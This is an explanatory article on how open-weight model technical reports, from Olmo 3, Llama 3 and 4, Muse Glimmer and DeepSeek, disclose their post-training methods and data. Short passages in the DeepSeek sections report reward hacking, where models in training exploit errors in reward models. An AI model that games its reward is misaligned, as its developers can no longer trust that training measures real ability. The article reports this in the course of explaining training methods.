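# What open-weight model technical reports disclose about their post-training

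## Post-training and what a report can disclose about it

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that. It turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and others release some of their models as open-weight models, which means they put the weights (the billions of numbers set during training) online so that anyone with the hardware can run them.

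Open weights usually come with some kind of document, but how much it discloses about post-training varies widely. This matters because post-training is a central source of capability differences among frontier systems, according to *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the methods by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Model Openness Framework* that the documents for many open models give limited information about training data, fine-tuning or alignment.

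### From base model to assistant

Given the prompt "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 17:45. How long is the journey?", a base model continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely. It may give the answer, or it may just as well add a second exercise, since worksheets often list one question after another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is *Value Drifts* (2025)'s "typically the first stage". The developer collects prompts with example responses, here perhaps "14:10 to 17:10 is three hours, and 35 minutes more makes 3 hours 35 minutes", and trains the model to imitate them. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the example response, training lowers the loss

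$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token after the ones before it. After enough examples the model answers questions instead of continuing worksheets.

Preference training works on comparisons. Suppose the model gives two responses to the train question, the worked answer above and a bare "3.35 hours", which is wrong. A person, or another model, marks the first as better. From many such pairs the developer can train a reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives any response a score, and then use reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards high scores while a penalty holds it near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the version from which this stage began:

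$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the judgements. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. It also doesn't need new answers generated during training, which saves a good deal of work, as the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

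Because the train question has one right answer, a developer can also train the model on it without asking anyone which response they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses, and a short program compares each final answer with "3 hours 35 minutes". Responses that match get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt.

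In distillation, a second model, the teacher, answers the train question, and the student learns from the teacher's text or token probabilities. When the student learns from text, the training step is the same as in SFT, but the response comes from the teacher. A developer can therefore describe the training of a distilled model as "fine-tuning on synthetic data" without mentioning distillation.

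Zhao and colleagues divide all these methods by the source of the responses. In off-policy learning, the responses come from outside the current model, written by a person, a teacher model or an earlier version. In on-policy learning, the current model writes them during training. A developer can publish off-policy data as a file, which discloses a large part of the recipe. On-policy responses don't exist before training, so another team needs the prompts, the reward and the code, and will get somewhat different responses when it runs them.

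Most pipelines apply several methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) report on a family of models whose data and code it also publishes, gives scores after each stage for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 66.2 after SFT, 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, it scored 83.9, 80.6 and 89.0 after the same stages. The drop after DPO is much larger than the variation Ai2 measured for that test (a standard deviation of about 0.9 between runs), so a stage can weaken one ability while improving another. Readers cannot identify the effect of each stage from a report that says only that the developer used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

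### What another team would need

Repeating a post-training run takes nine kinds of information. Olmo 3 Think, Ai2's reasoning model, supplies an example of each.

| Item | Olmo 3 Think, from Ettinger and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Base weights at 7 and 32 billion parameters, free to download |
| Prompts | About 2.25 million SFT examples (many prompts recur), 200,000 prompts for DPO, about 105,000 for reinforcement learning, each broken down by source |
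| Responses and their origin | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 for SFT; Qwen3 32B (preferred) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) for DPO |
| Annotator instructions | No annotators for the DPO pairs; the appendix prints the prompts for the model that judges chat responses |
| Reward models or checking programs | Symbolic comparison for mathematics, test cases for code, constraint checks for instructions, Qwen3 32B as judge for chat |
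| Settings | Tables in the appendix, plus public training code |
| Order of stages | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Compute | About 9 days, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors |
| Rule for the final checkpoint | Benchmark scores, informal "vibe tests" and, for SFT, a merge of two candidates |

Ai2 deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last parts of pretraining to prepare the model for post-training, so the starting checkpoint is less neutral than the term "base model" suggests. A team that applied the same post-training data to another base model would be running a different experiment. Ai2 also publishes the weights from each stage. For the 7-billion-parameter assistant, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the whole chain from base through SFT and DPO to the final model, so that others can start from an intermediate checkpoint.

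Which model generated the responses can determine whether a dataset helps at all. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made their SFT model worse. The same kind of response helped when they paired it with a much poorer one from Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the contrast. A report that gave the prompts but didn't name the two models would leave out what made the method work.

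When people judge responses, the written instructions they receive define what "better" means, such as whether a short correct answer beats a long one or when the assistant should refuse. When a model is the judge, its prompt defines this instead. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions given to data workers among the things a company should disclose.

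Differences in settings can cause trouble when post-training is rerun. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the post-training of the earlier OLMo 2 using one fixed version of Ai2's own scripts. By default, that version averages the SFT loss over the response tokens in each small batch of two examples, but Ai2's public log of its own 1-billion-parameter run records a sum. Averaging gives a batch of two short answers as much influence as a batch of two long ones, whereas summing weights every token equally. The rerun used the average for both models it compared, so its comparison stands, but it did not quite follow Ai2's recipe. Few written reports describe settings in this much detail.

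Compute figures help readers estimate what training cost and how much searching for settings came before the final run. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 tried four learning rates (the size of each update to the weights) during SFT, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. The search took about 37,000 processor-hours in total, and the chosen learning rate appears as a single number in a table.

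Developers can most easily forget to write down the last row of the table. Ai2 ended reinforcement learning for the first 32-billion-parameter release after 750 steps. It then continued the run to 2,300 steps and stopped because it had run out of compute, although the run was still producing gains. With the same data and method, the extra steps raised the score on IFBench, a harder test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 74.2 to 69.1. Another team cannot fully repeat the choice among SFT and DPO candidates either, because it depended partly on the staff's impressions in the "vibe tests".

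### Named, described, quantified, released

A report can disclose each of the nine items at one of four levels. Ai2 disclosed its preference dataset for Olmo 3 Think at the highest level, so this example shows what the lower levels would have left out.

If Ai2 had written only that it trained the model with DPO on preference pairs, it would have *named* the dataset. A reader would know that the stage took place but could not reproduce it.

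Ai2 *described* the dataset by explaining that a strong model wrote each preferred response, a weak model wrote each rejected one, and the prompts cover chat, mathematics, code, science and safety. Another team could build something similar from this description, but it would have to guess the size and the mixture.

It *quantified* the dataset by giving the total of 200,000 prompts and the count from each source, including 40,701 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 11,881 from three safety sets. The total matters because Ettinger and colleagues report that preference training works best when it stops early, and they tuned the size of the dataset along with the learning rate.

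Finally, Ai2 *released* the dataset as a file, so others can search it for test questions, remove one source and retrain, or rerun the training stage. *WildTrace* (2026) reran the stage with the companion dataset for Ai2's 7-billion-parameter assistant, starting from the released SFT checkpoint and making one pass through the data on eight processors.

The levels are not always cumulative. A developer may give the number of preference pairs without saying who judged them, so the dataset is quantified but not described. A developer may also release part of a dataset and only name the rest. A high level of disclosure for one item does not carry over to others. Downloadable weights are the most complete possible release of the finished model, but they reveal neither the prompts nor the reward.

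### Open weights, open source, open recipe

The word "open" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify what is open. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), one of the researchers behind Olmo, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and reserves "open source" for weights released with training data and code. He treats openness as a spectrum, with NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere between the two because NVIDIA publishes much but not all of the data. Licence terms also vary. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 licence requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to the model.

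The best-known formal standard comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source software licences. It announced version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, to some controversy (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make this possible, developers must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The same conditions apply to anything offered as "open source weights".

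Developers can disclose information about training data without releasing the data itself. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), sorts training data into four classes. It requires developers to share data that they may legally pass on, and to say where to find public data and where to get data from third parties, even for a fee. They must also describe in detail any data that they cannot share, such as personal medical records. When volunteers tried out the definition, Ai2's first OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, and Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, though OSI stresses that these results are not certifications.

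Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, objected in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data are the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers keep them secret makes no sense. OSI rejects the analogy, arguing that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the original data. It adds that requiring all of the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. OSI's case is fair for modifying a model but weaker for checking how a developer made one, and OSI itself accepts that its definition does not require full reproducibility.

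An open recipe is a narrower idea, but a more useful one for post-training. The developer publishes the data, code, settings and order of stages in enough detail for others to repeat the training. An open recipe can cover post-training alone, as Ai2's Tülu 3 does with a Llama base model from Meta. Conversely, a model can meet OSI's definition even if its developer withholds some preference data for privacy, but a second team would then have to collect its own.

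Historically, model weights have been much easier to obtain than post-training recipes. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) found that few early open alternatives to ChatGPT were released with their instruction-tuning data. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) examined 40 prominent language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that open and closed releases were roughly balanced for weights and for the code that runs the models, but that fine-tuning and alignment data were markedly more often closed.

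### Reports, model cards and launch posts

Developers disclose information about their models in three main kinds of document. A technical report is the longest and describes how the developer built the model and how it performs. It looks like a scientific article but usually has not been peer reviewed. White and colleagues require a technical report even for the lowest class of their openness scheme, but do not expect it to contain enough detail to reproduce the model. For the highest class, they ask for a research paper or an equally detailed report, together with datasets and intermediate checkpoints. A model card is shorter and describes the model's properties, intended uses, test results and risks for people who want to use it. A launch post announces the model on the developer's website. It is written to attract users and gives headline scores and perhaps a paragraph on training.

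A technical report is the developer's own account of its work. The developer chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what to leave out. A long, specific report gives outsiders more chances to notice errors, but they can check its claims directly only if the developer releases the materials behind them. Even then, a published dataset does not by itself prove that the developer trained on that exact file, though training logs and a successful rerun make it much more likely. Omissions are harder to interpret. If a report contains nothing about distillation, the developer may have used no teacher, or may have used one and preferred not to mention it.

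## Llama 3's long report and Llama 4's short one

Meta disclosed much less about post-training for Llama 4 than for Llama 3. In July 2024 it released the Llama 3.1 models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report with a full chapter on post-training. Less than nine months later it released Llama 4 with a launch post that covers post-training in a few paragraphs.

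### Six rounds of Llama 3 training

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, it collected new human judgements, trained a reward model on them, used it to choose responses for SFT, and then applied DPO. The best models from one round generated many of the responses for the next.

Annotators made the judgements while holding conversations with the models that averaged 3.8 turns. At each turn two models responded, and the annotator chose one response and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Annotators could also improve the chosen response by editing it or giving the model feedback, so some prompts have three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected. Meta trained only on pairs in the top two grades because the responses in the other pairs were too similar.

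The reward model starts from the pretrained model. For its objective, the chapter refers readers to Llama 2, Meta's previous generation. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, that objective lowers

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. Llama 2's version also demanded a minimum gap between the scores. Meta dropped this margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew.

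The next step is rejection sampling, in which the latest model generates 10 to 30 responses to each prompt from the annotation work and the reward model selects the best one. Meta then fine-tunes the pretrained model on the selected responses, synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. For the largest models, it used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for 8,500 to 9,000 steps. The chapter gives no batch size for this stage, so readers can't calculate how many examples the model processed.

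DPO then trains the fine-tuned model on preference pairs. The standard loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is again the model from before this stage. Each fraction measures how much more likely training has made a response. Take the train question again, with "3 hours 35 minutes" preferred to "3.35 hours". At the start both fractions equal 1, the expression in brackets is 0, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the right answer by 5 and lowers that of the wrong one by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, Meta's setting, the expression becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

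The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also fall to 0.31 if the right answer's log-probability dropped by 5 and the wrong one's by 15, although the model would then be less likely to give the right answer than before. Partly to prevent this, Meta added the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{masked}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(y_w)$$

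"Masked" refers to a second change, which leaves special formatting tokens out of the DPO term. These tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a response, appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly.

The chapter does not specify whether the added SFT loss is summed or averaged over the response's tokens. An average seems more likely, because responses in the preference data average 284 tokens, and a sum over that many would usually be much larger than the preference term, which starts at 0.69. The OLMo 2 rerun differed from Ai2's own recipe in the same kind of detail.

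For DPO, Meta mainly used the newest preference data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds, so that the pairs would resemble what the current model writes. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time. At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta also averaged the weights of models from experiments with different data or settings. The chapter doesn't say how many models went into each average or how Meta chose them, so another team would have to guess at this step even if it had all the data.

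Meta also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that generates new responses during training. Meta reports that direct preference optimization (DPO) needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The chapter gives no scores for this comparison.

### The data behind Llama 3

Meta published a breakdown of both datasets by category. The SFT column covers what Meta calls the "helpfulness" mix, and a separate chapter covers safety.

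| Category | Share of preference comparisons | Tokens per preference example | Share of SFT examples | Tokens per SFT example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 1,000 | 52.66% | 974 |
| Code | 6.93% | 1,621 | 14.89% | 753 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 1,299 | 3.01% | 521 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 708 | 21.19% | 662 |
| Exam-like | – | – | 8.14% | 298 |
| Long context | – | – | 0.11% | 38,136 |

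Most of Llama 3's human preference data covers general conversation. Code, reasoning and tool use make up a much larger share of the SFT data than of the preference data. Meta could generate examples for these skills and check many of them automatically.

The section on code shows how detailed the chapter is. Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples because it wanted more data than it could afford to have human experts write. Its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved when trained on the output of a larger model. The 405-billion-parameter model did not improve when trained on its own output, and sometimes got worse. Meta therefore needed information from outside the model, which it got by running the code.

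To produce about one million of the examples, Meta showed Llama 3 random snippets of code and asked it to write programming problems inspired by them. The model then solved each problem, explaining its reasoning in comments. A parser and a linter (a program that flags likely mistakes in code) checked the solution. The model also wrote unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results, and Meta ran the solution against them in an isolated container. When a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Meta kept only the dialogues whose solutions eventually passed every check. The model got about 20% of the solutions wrong at first and then corrected them.

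These checks are weaker than the answer key for a math problem because the same model writes both the solution and the tests, and it may change either one after a failure. Both can therefore contain the same error about what the problem requires, which lets a wrong solution pass. Meta acknowledges that the checks do not ensure complete correctness.

About 1.2 million more examples trained the model to explain, document and debug code, where running the code is a poor test of quality. For example, Llama 3 wrote documentation for existing code, then tried to reconstruct the code from the documentation alone. It graded the reconstruction against the original, and Meta kept the highest-graded examples. The remaining half a million or so examples presumably came from the third method in the chapter, translating programs from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP.

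Meta describes in detail one failure in filtering its code data. It used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge the correctness and style of coding responses and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. Meta then revised some of the responses to the hardest problems until they passed. If Meta had reported only that it filtered the code data with a model judge, a team copying the method would probably have repeated the mistake.

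For other languages, the chapter gives the origin of the SFT data:

| Source of multilingual SFT data | Share |
|---|---|
| Written by linguists and native speakers | 2.4% |
| Adapted from other language-processing tasks | 44.2% |
| Rejection sampling on human prompts | 18.8% |
| Translated reasoning problems | 34.6% |

Meta generally avoided machine translation, which can produce unnatural phrasing and carry over English cultural assumptions. It made an exception for quantitative reasoning because the language in these problems is simple, and it reports strong gains on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. To help collect better annotations, Meta also trained a multilingual expert by branching off the pretraining run and continuing on 90% multilingual tokens.

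When Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 only on short examples, the model lost much of the ability it had gained in pretraining to handle long documents. After testing different mixtures, Meta added 0.1% of synthetic long examples, such as code repositories with a key file removed or questions about a long document. These are long enough to make up about 5% of the tokens in the SFT mix, judging by the averages in the first table. Short examples were enough for DPO.

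Some parts of the chapter describe procedures but give few quantities. To reduce false statements, for instance, Meta took snippets from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write questions about them, and sampled several answers to each question without showing the model the snippet. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the training example. The chapter doesn't give the number of these examples or the effect of adding them.

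### What Llama 3's report leaves out

The chapter is long, but it leaves out much of what a reader would need to reproduce Llama 3's post-training. Meta released the pretrained weights, which let Ai2 build Tülu 3 on the same base models, but not the prompts, preference annotations or SFT data. The tables give percentages without totals, so readers can't tell whether the 81.99% of comparisons in general English amounts to a hundred thousand or several million.

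Readers can't calculate the missing total from the coding figures either, because Meta repeated some sources, downsampled others and changed the mix between rounds. The total would have been about 18 million if all 2.7 million synthetic examples had appeared once in the final SFT mix and made up all of its code.

The chapter also omits the instructions that annotators received and the companies, if any, that employed them. This is a serious gap because most of the comparisons concern general conversation, where no program can check the answer. Meta also did not release the reward model, which learned from the annotators' comparisons and selected much of the SFT data.

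Another team could build a pipeline with the same structure as Llama 3's, but could not test whether Meta's annotations, its synthetic data or its repeated rounds contributed most to the result. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports scores for the finished models but does not include a table of scores after each post-training stage like the one Ai2 published for Olmo 3.

### Llama 4 and its launch post

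Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its launch post describes a different order of stages: lightweight SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then lightweight DPO (quoted in Lockwood, *llama 4*). "Online" means the model generates new responses as it trains.

Meta explains that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too tightly. A model that has learned to imitate a narrow set of responses tries fewer alternatives during reinforcement learning, so it is less likely to find a better one. Meta saw this problem particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. To avoid it, Meta used Llama models to judge the difficulty of its SFT data and "removed more than 50% of our data tagged as easy" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). It also selected harder prompts for reinforcement learning.

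The quoted phrase could mean either that over half of all the data was easy and Meta removed it, or that Meta removed over half of the easy portion. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports the first reading. It reports that Meta removed the easiest 50% of training examples for the released models and 95% for Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta had previewed but not released. Neither reading gives the size of the original dataset.

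For Llama 3, Meta preferred DPO because reinforcement learning tended to be less stable and harder to scale. For Llama 4, it made reinforcement learning central and treated too much DPO as a problem. Both choices may have been right, since the models, tasks and reinforcement-learning methods all differed. But Meta published too little about Llama 4's pipeline for outsiders to work out why it changed its approach. They would need, at a minimum, the reward for each kind of task, the algorithm and a comparison with Llama 3's pipeline.

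Meta disclosed more about Llama 4's pretraining. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models cites figures of about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. The training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's interactions with Meta AI, the company's assistant.

The launch also caused a dispute about which model Meta had tested. LMArena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a score of 1417 there, near the top of the ranking, for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. Meta had tuned that version separately for conversation, and it was not the model people could download. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to optimize for human preference. The downloadable Maverick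 placed far lower when LMArena later ranked it.

Readers could tell from the label "experimental chat version" that the tested model differed from the release, but not how, so the score was of little use to anyone deciding whether to download Maverick. The gap between the two rankings also shows how much post-training can change a model's ranking on a test of human preference. Developers therefore need to identify exactly which weights produced a benchmark score, particularly when they have trained several versions and can choose which one to submit.

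Wan and colleagues, who compile Stanford's transparency index, note that Meta did not follow the launch post with a technical report. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), compiled by outsiders, gathers Meta's scattered disclosures into a single document and states that it is not an official Meta publication. Its post-training summary lists the same three stages as the launch post and can't supply the data sizes or rewards that Meta never published.

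### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on a personal computer. At launch, Meta disclosed little more about post-training than it had for Llama 4. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta said it used SFT, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. The model's page in NVIDIA's catalogue lists the training data's size and collection method as "Undisclosed".

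A technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), followed in October. It is much more informative than Llama 4's launch post, which it still cites as its source on Llama 4. It identifies the teacher as Muse Spark, Meta's larger proprietary model, and explains how Meta used that model throughout training.

Distillation began in pretraining, so Muse Glimmer had already learned a good deal from its teacher, Muse Spark, before post-training. During Muse Spark's pretraining, Meta recorded that model's 256 highest-scoring candidates for each next token. It trained Muse Glimmer to match them for the first 95% of Glimmer's pretraining. In two further stages before post-training, Meta added synthetic reasoning examples and demonstrations of tool use.

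For SFT, Meta collected attempts by the teacher model, Muse Spark, from several of its reinforcement-learning runs. It kept attempts whose reward exceeded a threshold and favoured later checkpoints, where the teacher was more capable. It also discarded every attempt that mentioned the teacher's identity, so that Muse Glimmer would not learn to present itself as Muse Spark. This filter also removes one of the simplest clues outsiders might use to detect undisclosed distillation.

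In the next stage, on-policy distillation, Muse Glimmer (the student) attempts a task, and Muse Spark (the teacher) supplies its own probabilities for each next token. If the student makes a mistake, it learns what the teacher would do from that point, a situation that the teacher's own successful attempts might never include. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from reward models, automatic checks and task success. Meta found that reinforcement learning consistently produced better results after distillation than directly after SFT.

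Meta trained the adjustable reasoning effort in the same runs. It divided the responses to each prompt into groups, each with a length penalty that matched a level of effort. Because the high-effort responses improved the model's abilities most, Meta used some prompts only at the higher levels. The report does not give the proportion of these prompts or the size of the penalties.

The synthetic data get the most detailed description. Meta built simulated digital lives for fictional users, each with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of emails, messages and calendar events. It then generated tasks within them and rubrics for grading the agent's work. When an agent succeeded despite a bad tool call, Meta kept the attempt but did not train on the faulty step. The appendix gives the fictional users' age distribution (Beta(2,5) with a minimum age of 18) and an abbreviated training record. But the post-training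 chapter does not give the number of such records Meta used, the learning rates, or the weights for the different rewards.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* also gives little evidence for its post-training choices. It compares several methods of compression, which makes the model small enough for a home computer, and reports their average scores across 15 benchmarks. It says that on-policy distillation beat a recipe based only on reinforcement learning, but gives no scores for that comparison.

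Meta calls Muse Glimmer open-source and released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The release consists of full-precision weights, compressed weights and a small helper model that speeds up generation. It does not include the training code, so it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

The dependence on Muse Spark also makes the training harder to repeat. At the August launch, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 soon. With those weights, other teams could try on-policy distillation with a Muse Spark teacher, but they would still have to generate their own substitutes for the token scores Meta recorded during the teacher's pretraining and the attempts it collected from intermediate checkpoints.

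## DeepSeek-V3, R1 and their successors

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed far more about the post-training of its reasoning model R1 than about that of V3, the general assistant it had released a month earlier. Peer review accounts for part of the difference. DeepSeek posted a preprint on R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version with a long supplement that September.

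### V3 and the unreleased model behind it

V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training began with two passes through about 1.5 million supervised fine-tuning examples and continued with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek produced the reasoning examples with the help of an internal version of R1, which it had not yet released. R1's answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems were accurate but long, badly formatted and full of unnecessary thinking, so DeepSeek first trained an expert model for each domain with SFT and reinforcement learning. The expert's training data included each problem in two forms: once with its original response, and once with R1's response and a system prompt (an instruction placed before the problem) asking for reflection and verification.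 After hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, the expert checked its work as R1 did, even without the system prompt. DeepSeek then used rejection sampling on the experts' responses to select V3's training examples.

For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek's previous assistant, V2.5, wrote the responses and human annotators checked them.

DeepSeek tested R1's data on V2.5 rather than on V3. With the added data, V2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 74.6 to 83.2, and its average response grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its score rose from 31.1 to 37.4, and its responses were only slightly longer. This is good evidence that the data helped V2.5, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed to V3's performance.

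In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used verifiable rewards wherever fixed rules could check the answer, and a reward model for the rest. The reward model judged whether a response matched the free-form reference answer, or scored the response without a reference when the question had no right answer, as in creative writing. DeepSeek trained the reward model on preference data that included written reasoning for each score, which it says reduces the risk that V3 would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For open-ended questions, it also used V3's own judgements, combined by voting.

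Post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours that DeepSeek counts for V3, or about 0.2%, and cost $10,000 at $2 an hour. The GPU-hour total excludes earlier research and experiments. It is also very unlikely to include the internal R1 model, since DeepSeek later reported that training the released R1 took 147,000 GPU hours. It is unclear whether the 5,000 hours cover the expert models. The post-training figure is therefore a poor guide to what another team would have to spend if it had no reasoning model to start from.

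The V3 report does not divide the 1.5 million examples by domain or give the number of prompts used for reinforcement learning. It gives the formula for GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train both V3 and R1, but not the values DeepSeek used in it.

### GRPO with four answers

In GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to a prompt $q$, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each response, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

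$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the model answers the question about the train journey four times and only one answer is "3 hours 35 minutes", the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A rare success or a rare failure has the largest effect. If three of the four answers were right, each would have an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong answer would have −1.73.

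If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A team with the right algorithm would therefore still waste much of its computing time if its prompts were too easy or too hard for its model.

The full objective, which training maximizes, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

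averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the responses, so $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely a response has become since then. The clip function limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the right answer is 1.2 times as likely as before. The KL term is the same kind of penalty as in RLHF.

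PPO, which Meta tried and rejected for Llama 3, uses the same kind of clipping as GRPO but needs a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. That prediction is difficult when a model reasons at length, because the model may later correct what it wrote at the start. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. In that test, GRPO's main benefit was that it needed less memory and less tuning.

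### R1-Zero: two rewards and no examples

DeepSeek first applied GRPO on a large scale to R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor to R1. *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), explains that the company started from V3's base model and skipped SFT because it suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning that the model tried.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with only two rewards, weighted equally. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests, and the format reward on whether the model put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen the models being trained exploit errors in the reward models during long runs (reward hacking).

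At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Training ran for 10,400 steps with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.001. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model, so the KL penalty limited changes within each 400-step period but allowed much larger changes over the whole run. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

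The responses also grew longer and contained more reflection. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" became common only after about step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as behaviour the model developed without instruction. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The two changes came close enough together that the new limit may explain part of the increase in "wait". DeepSeek also acknowledges that its pretraining data contained a significant amount of written reasoning, so the base model had already been trained on text in this style.

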